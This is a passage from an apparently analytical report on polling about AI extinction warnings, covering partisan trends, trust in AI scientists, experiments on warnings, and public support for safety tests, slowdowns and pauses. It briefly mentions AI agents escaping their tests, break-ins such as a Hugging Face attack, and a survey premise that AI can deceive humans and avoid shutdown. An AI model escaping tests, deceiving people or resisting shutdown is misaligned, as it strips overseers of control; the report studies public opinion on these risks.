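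YouGov's own reports describe September more dramatically. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll of 18 to 21 September, and *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* links growing worry in Britain to that month's series of warnings. These reports are a reason not to rule out an effect, but an increase since 2023, or even since the spring, would justify either headline, and much of that increase could have come before the warnings. The other pollsters' American results suggest that September's warnings raised concern by a few points at most, if at all.

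### Jobs, data centres and break-ins

Even a clear rise in concern in September would have had several possible causes. Warnings of extinction should mainly affect what people think about extinction, while fear of unemployment or irritation at a noisy data centre should show up more in answers to questions about AI's effect on society.

Worry about jobs is the most plausible cause of general discontent. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a mid-September survey of 2,051 adults in which people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways. Trends among young adults fit this explanation. Gallup found that between 2025 and 2026 the share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good rose by 11 points, the largest rise of any age group, and the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose by 13 points. Pew Research Center (2026)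 found that concern among people aged 30 and over rose mainly between the 2021 and 2023 surveys, but concern among younger adults has kept rising, and 55 percent of them are now more concerned than excited.

Fear for jobs does not explain every change in concern. In spring 2025, when YouGov recorded growing concern about extinction, American workers were no more worried about losing their own jobs than in 2023. The share who expected AI to cut jobs in their industry fell from 48 percent in August 2024 to 31 percent in June 2025. In February 2026, a larger share, 63 percent, thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in the country as a whole, but YouGov (2026) found no significant change from the previous September.

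A fear that was already widespread can explain why so many people disliked AI before the warnings of 2026, but not why they would dislike it more afterwards. London Mercury's *Reuters/Ipsos poll finds growing anxiety over AI adoption* reported in June that half of Americans feared someone in their household could lose a job because of AI. In the October poll of voters, 84 percent saw AI as a threat to American workers, compared with 60 percent for illegal immigration. The 84 percent figure isn't directly comparable with the 71 percent who were concerned in August 2025 about AI putting too many people out of work permanently, according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025). The questions were different, and people can see AI as a threat to workers without fearing permanent unemployment.

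Opposition to data centres has also grown, particularly on the left. Common Dreams cites an Associated Press poll from September 2026 in which about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025. Concerns about electricity prices and water supplies could easily affect whether someone calls AI bad for society, so they could account for part of any rise in that answer, even though they have little to do with whether AI will cause human extinction.

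The break-ins by AI agents are the hardest cause to separate from the warnings, because the experts cited them as evidence. The dates help slightly, since the August Reuters/Ipsos poll came after the Hugging Face attack in July. Its figure of 36 percent already included people's first reaction to the attack, so that reaction can't explain the 3-point change that followed. But more news about agents escaping their tests came out over the following weeks, and no poll can show whether a worried respondent was thinking of Hugging Face or of Coxon.

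The causes matter less for the question about the future of humankind. Break-ins, resignations and open letters would all be expected to raise the share of people who saw a danger, but after fourteen months of them that share had barely changed. Their combined effect must have been small, unless something else was reassuring people at the same time.

### Democrats and Republicans

National figures can stay level while large groups move in opposite directions. This is what happened to Pew Research Center's series after 2023. The table shows the share of each party's supporters, including independents who lean towards it, who were more concerned than excited:

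| Year | Republicans | Democrats | Democrats minus Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% | −14 |
| 2022 | 45% | 31% | −14 |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% | −13 |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% | −9 |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | +1 |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% | +7 |

Up to 2023, concern rose by similar amounts in both parties, 14 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats. Both groups were presumably reacting to the same thing, whether ChatGPT, the warnings or both. Since then, concern has risen by 10 points among Democrats and fallen by 10 among Republicans. The change comes mainly from liberal Democrats, among whom concern rose from 45 to 63 percent, and conservative Republicans, among whom it fell by 14 points. Concern among moderates in both parties did not change significantly.

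If everyone took their views from the same experts, concern could start at different levels among each party's supporters but should move in the same direction. It did until 2023 but not afterwards, though Hinton, Bengio and others were repeating much the same message. At least one party's supporters must have been responding to something else or interpreting the same warnings differently.

Zaller's theory fits this pattern better. It predicts that when party leaders disagree, the people who follow politics most closely will move furthest apart, and committed liberals and conservatives tend to follow it more closely than moderates. The parties also drew level in 2025, the year Donald Trump returned to the White House. He has since given his supporters a clear signal by calling the warnings about AI a "hoax", The Pulse of NH reports. After the September warnings, he said he saw no threat from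 AI, while Democrats called for stricter control, according to Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество*. The theory predicts a wider gap after this exchange, but the latest figures in the table are from June 2026, before it took place.

Leaders' signals don't fully explain the pattern. Steve Bannon, a prominent figure on the hard right, has called for federal action on AI alongside Bernie Sanders. Conservatives' concern about extinction on YouGov's question was also almost the same in 2026 as in 2023, even though conservative Republicans had become much less concerned about AI in daily life. Perhaps they had come to see AI as good for business, or as something their own side was promoting, without changing their minds about the risk of extinction. Liberals' concern about extinction did change, possibly because expert warnings persuaded them but not conservatives.

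Expectations about jobs diverged by party in a similar way. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats who thought AI would lead to fewer jobs rose from 58 to 75 percent, while the share of Republicans fell from 70 to 68 percent. Fear of job losses may therefore have caused some of the growth in Democrats' concern. Or Democrats may have first turned against AI for political reasons, for instance because its makers seemed close to Trump, and then become more willing to believe negative claims about it.

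A party's average level of concern can also change because different people identify with the party over time. If some Republicans who were worried about AI stopped calling themselves Republicans, the party's average would fall even if no one became less worried. Young people, whose concern has grown the most, may also have changed parties at a different rate from older people.

### A survey that could settle the question

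Interviewing the same people before and after a warning, which pollsters call a panel, would solve several of these problems. A panel shows who changed their minds, and researchers can group people by the party they supported at the start. It also detects smaller changes. Suppose that in a panel of 1,241 people, 10 percent began to call AI's effect on society negative after a warning and 7 percent stopped doing so, a net rise of 3 points. Because everyone else gave the same answer twice, the margin of error is about 2.3 points before adjusting for weighting, so the rise would be detectable. It would be too small to detect with two separate polls of about that size.

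The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania has run one such panel. It surveyed 1,330 randomly recruited US adults about AI between 17 February and 20 March 2026, and interviewed 1,241 of them (93 percent) again between 16 June and 19 July. The second round ended nine days before the employees published "Pacing the Frontier", so it is a good baseline for the warnings that followed. A third round with the same questions would show how many people changed their minds over the summer and autumn.

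A panel survey alone would still not separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of other news. The questionnaire would have to include separate questions about extinction, jobs, data centres and hacking, and one about a danger unrelated to AI, such as nuclear war, in case people had become more anxious generally. It should also include a question about which warnings people had heard of. If concern about extinction rose mostly among people who had heard of the warnings, and the other worries stayed level, the warnings would be the most likely cause.

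Exact dates would also help. Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September, so a pollster who was interviewing people throughout that week could compare those who answered just before his post with those who answered just after it. Little else would have changed in between. People who reply on a survey's first day may differ from those who need reminding, but the pollster could check for this by comparing their ages, party affiliations and use of AI.

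Even then, people would have chosen whether to read the warning, and those who did may have been more open to it. Only an experiment in which researchers randomly choose who sees a warning removes that problem.

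## Whom do people believe when they hear a warning about AI?

People who have warned that AI could kill everyone include university researchers, employees who resigned from AI companies, and the heads of those companies. Americans trust these groups to very different degrees, so a warning may persuade more people if it comes from one group than another.

### Researchers and company leaders

In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute paid the consulting firm Bryson Gillette to ask 2,000 US adults whom they would trust most for guidance on AI safety. The firm's slides, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), rank AI researchers at universities first, followed by international bodies, AI researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists. One in five respondents trusted nobody.

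The institute's headline figure of 69 percent combines both kinds of researcher with the international bodies. It presumably counts everyone who picked at least one of the three, so the share who trust university researchers is probably much lower. The result also suits the sponsor, a non-profit that issues warnings about AI. If the questionnaire followed the order of the slides, people read about superhuman AI and rated its dangers, including extinction, before they said whom they trusted. That could have made outside experts more appealing than they would be in a neutral survey.

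Distrust of every source was more common among people who were very concerned about AI's long-term impact, at 30 percent, so their worry probably doesn't depend on trusting a particular expert. The figure was 35 percent among people who had never used AI and 29 percent among conservatives.

People who knew little about AI's current abilities trusted company executives and engineers about as much as academic researchers, while people who knew more trusted the executives and engineers less than the researchers. But Bryson Gillette scored people as more knowledgeable if they said that AI can already deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down, so people who accept the warnings would have scored higher. The link between knowledge and distrust of companies may therefore be partly circular.

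Other polls also find little trust in AI companies and their leaders. A Quinnipiac University poll in September 2026 found that 45 percent of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29 percent had "not so much", and only 3 percent had a lot. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of the same month, reported by The Straits Times, 73 percent worried that the companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. Opinion in Britain seems similar. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reports that three in five people there "aren't fans" of the AI giants.

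In Quinnipiac's poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in these leaders and 73 percent were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, so at least 47 percent must have given both answers. A person can think a chief executive unfit to look after a dangerous technology and still believe him when he admits that it is dangerous, because the admission seems to go against his interests. General questions about trust can't separate these two judgements, but an experiment could do so by showing people the same warning attributed to different speakers.

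### AI scientists and other scientists

The Annenberg Public Policy Center has compared public views of AI scientists with views of other scientists, using a randomly recruited panel of US adults. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, report average ratings from 1 to 5, where a higher score is more favourable:

| Quality | AI scientists, February 2025 | Scientists in general, February 2025 | Climate scientists, November 2023 |
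|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Unbiased in their area | 2.79 | 3.24 | 3.31 |
| Share the respondent's values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |

AI scientists got their lowest score for unintended consequences, and Walter and colleagues say this perception drives the difference between AI and other fields. But in their data, the gap between AI scientists and scientists in general was slightly larger for trustworthiness (0.59 points) than for unintended consequences (0.52). The gap was much smaller for competence (0.26), so Americans seem to doubt the motives of AI scientists more than their ability.

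The low score for unintended consequences is an odd kind of distrust, because people who give it roughly agree with the scientists who issue warnings. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found that 69.5 percent of the Americans surveyed expected the use of AI in science and technology to have harmful unintended outcomes. It isn't clear whom people had in mind when they rated "AI scientists". Someone who pictured an OpenAI employee may have given a lower score than someone who pictured a professor.

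Familiarity did not improve these ratings, which barely changed between February 2024 and February 2025 while more Americans took up AI.

Liberals rated AI scientists only 0.28 points higher than conservatives did, compared with gaps of 0.85 for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists. An AI scientist in early 2025 could therefore expect a similarly cool reception from both sides of American politics. This may have changed, because Democrats and Republicans now differ more in how concerned they are about AI.

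If people worried about AI mainly because scientists told them to, those who defer most to science should worry most. A survey of 2,519 US adults by Eom and colleagues allows a rough check. It measured how far people accept science as a source of knowledge and public guidance, and asked how risky AI would be for society. Among those who accepted science's authority most, 48.4 percent chose one of the two highest risk ratings, compared with 52.9 percent of those who accepted it least. Deference to science evidently didn't make people more worried overall. The check is rough because the measure of deference also includes confidence that science and technology benefit society, which would tend to lower a person's estimate of the risk. The survey also ended in mid-October 2025, before the call to prohibit superintelligence and the warnings of 2026.

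### The argument that warnings are a sales pitch

Critics have offered a commercial reason to doubt the warnings. Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end the species. Serazio writes that the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to.

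Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and the co-founder of the online education company Coursera, goes further. NDTV Profit (2026) reports a speech in New Delhi in which he said that businesses have strong incentives to "hype up AI fears". The argument has five parts:

- AI companies profit when investors and customers believe their technology is extremely powerful.
- Talk of extinction makes people believe this.
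- The same talk frightens governments into passing rules that hurt competitors, especially those who publish models for anyone to use free of charge.
- Companies issue the warnings for these reasons.
- The danger of extinction is therefore not real, or not serious.

Serazio accepts the first two and rejects the last, because he thinks a warning can be "*both* alarmist and advertising". Ng accepts all five, though he also has other reasons for thinking the danger isn't real.

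OpenAI and Anthropic have a financial incentive to warn about AI, as both are considering stock market listings that could value them at a trillion dollars or more. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of the companies' alarm could be marketing ahead of those listings. But critics of the warnings have interests too. Jensen Huang, who called the warnings "cheap" and "made up", runs Nvidia, which sells chips to the companies that a slowdown would restrain.

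It is much less clear that extinction talk attracts customers. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. Companies' advertisements show AI organising a book club or helping a child write a fan letter. Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping* suggests that constant reminders of danger are damaging the industry's image, and cites a poll from March 2026 in which 57 percent said the risks of AI outweigh its benefits. Huang blamed the backlash on "doomers" in January, according to Futurism's *AI CEOs Baffled by Hatred of Their Technology*. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports that almost one in four adults in Britain told the pollster Opinium that the warnings had led them to use AI less or give it up. People are often wrong about why they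 changed a habit, but these answers suggest that the warnings put some customers off.

Investors may react differently, because they care about how powerful the technology will become and can profit from it without liking it. Ng says the tactic works on them. This is plausible, but he offered no figures. Investors can also judge a company by its revenue and products, so it is hard to say how much money the warnings themselves brought in.

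How well Ng's point about regulation holds depends on which rule the person giving the warning wants. A ban on publishing powerful models would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from free competitors. The prohibition on superintelligence that many scientists called for in October 2025 would stop the leading companies from building what they most want to build. A general pause would hurt them too, although it might help whichever company was ahead when the pause started.

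The claim about motive is the weakest part of the argument, at least as an explanation of the warnings as a whole. Hinton left Google before he began his public warnings. Stuart Russell is a university professor, and Des Browne, who joined him in comparing superintelligence with nuclear war, is a former British defence secretary. None of them runs a company that sells frontier AI, though they could gain attention or influence. Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic and wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". About half of the researchers who answered AI Impacts' latest survey put the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10 percent or more, and their answers brought their employers no publicity.

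What companies do with their products is more ambiguous. In spring 2026 Anthropic limited access to Mythos, a cybersecurity tool, saying criminals might misuse it. Altman mocked this as "fear-based marketing", but OpenAI soon restricted access to a security tool of its own. Holding back a product loses the company sales but also advertises the product's power, so it could reflect either real concern or marketing. The pauses in training that followed the break-ins of summer 2026 are harder to explain as marketing, since they delayed future products and drew attention to the companies' own failures. The companies might still have paused because they feared lawsuits or new laws rather than extinction.

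Even if every company exaggerated for money, the danger could still be real. Ng's separate argument against the danger compares AI with aviation. Engineers can't control aeroplanes perfectly, but they made them safe by repeatedly finding and fixing problems, and he expects the same of AI. He regards the Hugging Face attack as this kind of problem. The comparison works for failures that people survive and can learn from. Those who warn of extinction fear a failure that would leave nobody to investigate it, so they would reject the comparison for that case.

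Ng also said businesses have an incentive to claim that "my rogue AI did it", because the claim shifts blame from the people who ran the system. This is a good reason to want outside investigators after an incident. Ng's point applies less well to warnings about the future, because nothing has happened yet that anyone could be blamed for.

The argument therefore justifies some suspicion of a company that warns about its own products, particularly before a stock market listing, but it gives little reason to doubt the same warning from someone who isn't selling anything.

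Pollsters seem not to have asked Americans directly whether they think the warnings are hype, at least in the main national polls of autumn 2026. Quinnipiac's results suggest that at most 25 percent of adults think the companies invented the danger. That is the share who were "not so concerned" or "not concerned at all" about the threat to human survival, and people who thought the danger was invented would presumably be among them. Many in that group will have had other reasons, such as never having thought about it. Far more people could suspect that executives exaggerate a real danger for profit, which would fit the low trust in them.

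### What happens when people hear a warning

To find out whether warnings change minds, researchers have to show people a warning and measure its effect. Rethink Priorities (2023) did the first part on 2 and 3 June, within days of the one-sentence statement on extinction. It showed the statement to 2,407 US adults recruited online and weighted the results to match the population. It estimated that 59 percent of Americans agreed with the statement and 26 percent disagreed. When it asked about support and opposition instead, it estimated that 58 percent supported the statement and 22 percent opposed it.

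Everyone in the Rethink Priorities poll saw the statement, so there was no comparison group. The results show that the statement was popular, but not whether it persuaded anyone. Rethink Priorities also cautioned that people who agree with such a statement may not support any particular policy.

Rethink Priorities' question about daily worry is more informative because it had asked the same question in April. The share of people who worried at most a little about AI's negative effects fell from 72 percent in April to 68 percent in June. Rethink Priorities estimated that a randomly chosen person from June would be more worried than a randomly chosen person from April 52 percent of the time, counting ties as half. No change would give 50 percent. The warning and the heavy news coverage around it had at most a tiny effect on everyday worry.

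A study at Harvard, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), found much larger changes in a very different setting, a book event on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares argued for about 13 minutes that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the same survey before and after.

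Participants chose from seven ranges to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from the range centred on 50 percent to the range centred on 70 percent. This overstates the change, because the median moved up just one wide range. The average rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of participants gave the same answer both times.

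The effect depended heavily on how much people said they already knew about the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose the most. The obvious explanation is that they were hearing the arguments for the first time, while the experts had already taken them into account. But the expert row provides almost no evidence of a fall, because it rests on two people who changed their minds. Kestin and Soares also asked about prior familiarity only after the event, so people shaken by the talk might have been more likely to say they had known little beforehand.

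The study has other weaknesses. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the paper, and he leads an institute that exists partly to spread this warning. The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk. Some people may have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted, though the survey was anonymous. Forty people answered only the first survey, and leaving them out would exaggerate the talk's effect if it had impressed them less than the others. Nobody surveyed the audience again a month later.

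Most importantly, the audience chose to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its median estimate at the start was about 50 percent, while the median American in Rethink Priorities' June 2023 poll put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 15 percent. Before the talk, 93 percent of the Harvard audience already agreed with the one-sentence statement, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a July 2023 YouGov poll and around 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. An hour-long talk is also far more exposure to the argument than most people ever get, and short messages about existential risk did badly in the test by Trippenbach and colleagues.

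Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich avoided most of these problems by randomly assigning people to see different news headlines about AI. The headlines presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms, or stressed its benefits. Their three experiments, published in 2025, had 10,800 participants in total and tested the common complaint that extinction warnings draw attention to a speculative disaster and away from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions.

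They found that headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks without reducing their concern about immediate harms. People were much more concerned about the immediate harms in every case. This is better evidence than the Harvard study provides that a warning can raise concern among people who did not go looking for it. But participants answered in the same session in which they read the headlines, and the effect could easily vanish within weeks. That would explain why national polls moved so little after the real warnings.

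### Telling people that experts agree

People learn from a single warning what some experts think, whereas researchers who study opinion on climate change have tried telling people how many experts agree. In the gateway belief model, which Sander van der Linden and colleagues set out in 2015, people first learn that nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. This corrects their estimate of how much scientists agree, which is usually too low. They then become more convinced that climate change is real, caused by humans and worrying, and these beliefs increase their support for action.

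The evidence is stronger for the early steps than for the last one. In the 2015 experiment, Americans who read that 97 percent of climate scientists agree raised their estimate of the agreement by about 13 points. A later test with more than 10,000 people in 27 countries, published in 2024, found that a similar message corrected people's estimates and slightly increased their belief and worry. The message did not directly increase their support for public action.

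The first difficulty with AI is finding something experts agree on. AI researchers' estimates of the risk of catastrophe range from almost nothing to near certainty, so no one could honestly say that 97 percent of them expect one. Saying that half of them put the risk at 10 percent or more would also tell people that the other half put it lower. Evidence from environmental policy suggests that such disagreement matters. In a 2014 experiment, Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen found that even modest dissent among scientists reduced Americans' support for environmental measures.

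It would be accurate to tell people that experts agree on a weaker claim. Most of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed want more safety research, and experts agree even more widely that companies should test their models for dangerous capabilities. But most of the public already wants companies to meet safety standards, so a message about testing could change few minds. It might do more to raise AI among people's priorities, since concern about AI is weakest when people rank it against other issues.

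A second difficulty is that the model depends on people taking expert agreement as evidence, but Americans rate AI scientists as much less trustworthy than climate scientists. People who suspect the experts of selling something could take their agreement as a sign of a shared interest. But liberals and conservatives differ little in those ratings, so the message that experts agree could be less divisive for AI than it has been for climate change.

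Neither Rethink Priorities nor Kestin and Soares measured the effect of learning how far experts agree, so their results can't show whether the model works for AI. A direct test would first ask people to guess what share of AI researchers put the risk of extinction above some level, then give the true figure to a randomly chosen half of them. The initial guess matters because the true figure could raise or lower people's concern, depending on what they had assumed. In 2023 the typical American gave a higher probability of extinction than the typical researcher did. If people assume that most experts are as alarmed as Hinton or Hubinger, learning the true figure could make them less worried.

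## Do people want AI proved safe before it is released, and by whom?

Most people tell pollsters that AI should be safe before companies release it, but they could be asking for any of four things. They may want independent experts to test each new system, the law to set safety standards that it must meet, companies to work more slowly, or companies to stop until someone has shown that the next system is safe. Support for one of these demands doesn't imply support for the others, since a company could, for example, pass every outside test and still work at full speed.

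### Tests and legal standards

The British government commissioned an early international survey ahead of its 2023 AI safety summit. That October, the pollster Deltapoll interviewed about 1,100 adults online in each of nine countries. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* (2023) reports that the share who agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI to ensure it is safe ranged from 59 percent in Japan to 76 percent in Britain and Singapore. This is the mildest of the four demands, because people could agree with it without deciding what should happen to a system that fails or whether a company may refuse the test.

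A British poll from early 2025 went further. BGR reports that 87 percent would back a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. YouGov ran the poll for ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, and TIME published the results. MLex's *AI-specific regulation backed by four in five UK adults, survey shows* gives a similar figure for mandatory testing before release.

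In September 2025, 76 percent of 2,000 adults in the United States said that AI companies should have to prove their systems safe before releasing them, and 12 percent disagreed. The progressive campaign group Demand Progress published the poll as *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025). A year later, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86 percent of Americans supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent were opposed.

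In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of October 2026, 80 percent of Democratic voters and 61 percent of Republican voters wanted stricter government regulation of AI, CNA reported. In Britain, 69 percent of respondents to a September 2026 Opinium poll wanted more regulation of AI and 6 percent wanted less, according to LBC.

The White House accord of September 2026 would meet only part of this demand, because it is voluntary and most people in these polls want binding requirements for companies.

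### A slower pace

In late September 2026, AP-NORC asked a random sample of 2,140 US adults about the speed of AI development. Boston 25 News reports that 64 percent called it too fast, 27 percent about right and 8 percent too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said it was too fast. In a poll covered by Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, registered voters gave similar answers about the use of AI.

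People can think AI is moving too fast without wanting it slowed down. When Reuters/Ipsos asked directly about a slowdown in September 2026, 55 percent of adults said it would be a good thing and 13 percent said it would be a bad thing, The Straits Times reported. About a third were unsure or didn't answer.

Many people wanted a slower pace before the warnings of 2026. In July 2023, 72 percent of American voters wanted to slow AI development and 8 percent wanted to speed it up, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). The two polls asked different questions of different groups, so the drop from 72 to 55 percent doesn't show that support for a slower pace has fallen.

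### Stopping until AI is safe

Support for a halt depends mostly on what else people can choose. The clearest evidence comes from the AI Policy Institute, an American think tank that advocates a cautious approach to AI. In June 2026 it gave the same 1,007 likely voters a series of choices between two policies.

One policy would ban building AI systems more powerful than today's until research had proved that they would be safe. Voters preferred this ban to no regulation by 63 to 17 percent. When the alternative was mandatory guardrails, meaning safety measures and security standards required by law, only 21 percent chose the ban and 66 percent chose the guardrails. At least 42 percent of voters therefore chose the ban in the first case but not in the second. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) concludes that these voters were rejecting a lack of rules more than calling for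 a ban.

This is a reasonable reading, but the wording of the comparison favours guardrails. The full questionnaire, AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), describes guardrails that would have to prevent people from using AI to make biological weapons and prevent AI from evading human control. Anyone who believed the guardrails would do this had little reason to want a ban as well. Many researchers doubt that anyone can yet guarantee control of a much more capable system, so a strict guardrails law might also stop development.

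In the same survey, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it. At least 61 percent therefore endorsed this condition but didn't choose the ban over guardrails. These answers could be consistent. The ban would cover any AI more powerful than today's systems, including AI that a voter might not consider smarter than humans, and the guardrails were also meant to provide control.

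Quinnipiac's September poll offered respondents four views of what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47 percent chose to slow down. Together, 77 percent wanted companies to stop or slow down, but most of that group chose slowing down.

In September 2026, Public First conducted a poll for Politico in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany. It asked people whether further AI development should pause to reduce the risks, because AI was already good enough, or continue because of its significant benefits. Slowing development was not an option. Between 45.1 and 50.8 percent in each country chose the pause, and between 30.6 and 39.8 percent chose to continue, according to *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, an article on the Ukrainian-language news site Irtafax. Digi24's *Panica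 legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* describes this as a majority in favour of a pause, but support was highest in Britain, where it barely passed 50 percent.

| Poll | Proposed halt | Alternative | Chose the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, US, June 2026 | Ban on more powerful AI until research proves it safe | No regulation | 63% |
| AI Policy Institute, US, June 2026 | The same ban | Mandatory guardrails | 21% |
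| Politico, in Irtafax, six countries, September 2026 | Pause to reduce the risks | Continue for the benefits | 45–51% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, US, September 2026 | Stop until safety can be evaluated | Slow down, or one of two other answers | 30% |

People are also more likely to support pausing AI until certain conditions are met than stopping it outright. In Opinium's British poll, 37 percent wanted to pause the most powerful systems until stronger safeguards were in place and 18 percent wanted to stop development altogether. CBS News likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but very few wanted to stop it completely.

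In the Future of Life Institute's American survey of autumn 2025, 64 percent of respondents opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, according to Bryson Gillette, which ran the survey. That figure includes the 30 percent of all respondents who thought nobody should ever develop it. If they meant what they said, no proof of safety would satisfy them. That leaves about 34 percent who would allow superhuman AI once someone had confirmed that it could be controlled and made safe.

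Bryson Gillette also asked people to rate several approaches separately. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. At least about a third must have supported both, even though a pause would stop the development that the first approach allows. People who rate policies one at a time seem to express a general wish for caution rather than choose a particular law.

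### Polls paid for by campaigners

Each campaign group's headline result fits the policy it favours. The Future of Life Institute wants to prohibit superintelligence, and it reports that 64 percent oppose building superhuman AI now. The AI Policy Institute prefers mandatory safeguards, and in its poll safeguards had more support than a ban. Its director, Daniel Colson, had already said of a 2024 poll, in TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*, that "stopping AI development is not seen as an option".

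Without inventing anything, a sponsor can change support for a halt by 40 points through its choice of which alternatives to offer. Sponsors also choose how to describe the results. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports that 73 percent of Britons favour "halting the quick development of superintelligence", which could mean stopping the work or only slowing it. BGR reports that 60 percent supported a ban on developing smarter-than-human AI in the same poll. ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) also found that 60 percent wanted public policy to prevent superintelligence.

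Some campaigners' questions also lead people towards an answer. The AI Policy Institute asked people whether they agreed with a statement that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed, and 84 percent did. Someone who doubted the risk but saw no harm in Congress looking into it could not answer accurately. Demand Progress asked about AI helping to develop biological or nuclear weapons before asking about proof of safety.

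Sponsorship by campaigners makes no obvious difference to how much support polls find for safety standards. Quinnipiac, a university pollster, found more support than Demand Progress, a campaign group, did. The independent polls found less support for halting development than the campaigners' most favourable questions did, but none repeated those questions word for word, so the gap could come from the options offered, the sponsor's choice of wording or both.

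### When people have to give something up

Briefly mentioning a drawback in a poll question has little visible effect on support for regulation. Quinnipiac found 86 percent support for independent standards even though its question mentioned slower development. In Britain, two-thirds of the public wanted AI companies closely regulated "even if that slows development", according to ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*, which covers King's College London research. That is close to the 69 percent who told Opinium they wanted more regulation when the question mentioned no drawback.

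Support falls further when people must choose between caution and faster progress. In a Demand Progress poll, 76 percent wanted companies to prove their systems safe, but only 54 percent of the same sample preferred more government oversight with slower progress to less oversight with faster progress. The share favouring speed was 11 points higher than the share who had said no to proof of safety, and the share who were unsure also rose by 11 points, from 12 to 23 percent. Much of the lost support seems to have turned into uncertainty rather than opposition.

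Other polls that made people choose found more support for caution, partly because fewer people were undecided:

| American poll | Caution | Speed | Caution, leaving out the undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, May 2026: protect the public or promote innovation | 80% | 19% | 81% |
| Axios Harris, 2025: get AI right even if progress is slower, or advance rapidly | 77% | 23% | 77% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026: safe development or staying ahead of the world | 73% | 23% | 76% |
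| Demand Progress, September 2025: more oversight or faster progress | 54% | 23% | 70% |

The Fox News figures come from Balara's *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), and the Axios Harris figures from The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). Some of these polls offered an easy choice. The Axios Harris poll had people choose between getting AI right and rushing at the risk of mistakes, and few would choose the second. Demand Progress's question is a better test because many Americans dislike "more government oversight" in itself.

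When the AI Policy Institute asked voters about several of its proposals, it included arguments against them, such as red tape and too much government control. A majority still supported each one, from 55 percent for agreeing shared safety standards with other countries to 71 percent for a bill requiring safety tests before release. The institute didn't ask the same questions without the arguments, so it's unclear how many supporters the arguments put off.

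### Are these answers cheap?

People could say yes in these surveys without paying a higher price, waiting longer for a medical treatment or losing a tool they use at work. It is reasonable to suspect that many would change their minds if saying yes had these consequences.

The drawback of safety standards that pollsters mention most is slower AI development. For the 64 percent who already think AI is developing too fast, a slowdown is not a drawback, so their support for standards "even if AI slows down" doesn't show whether they would give up something they value for safety.

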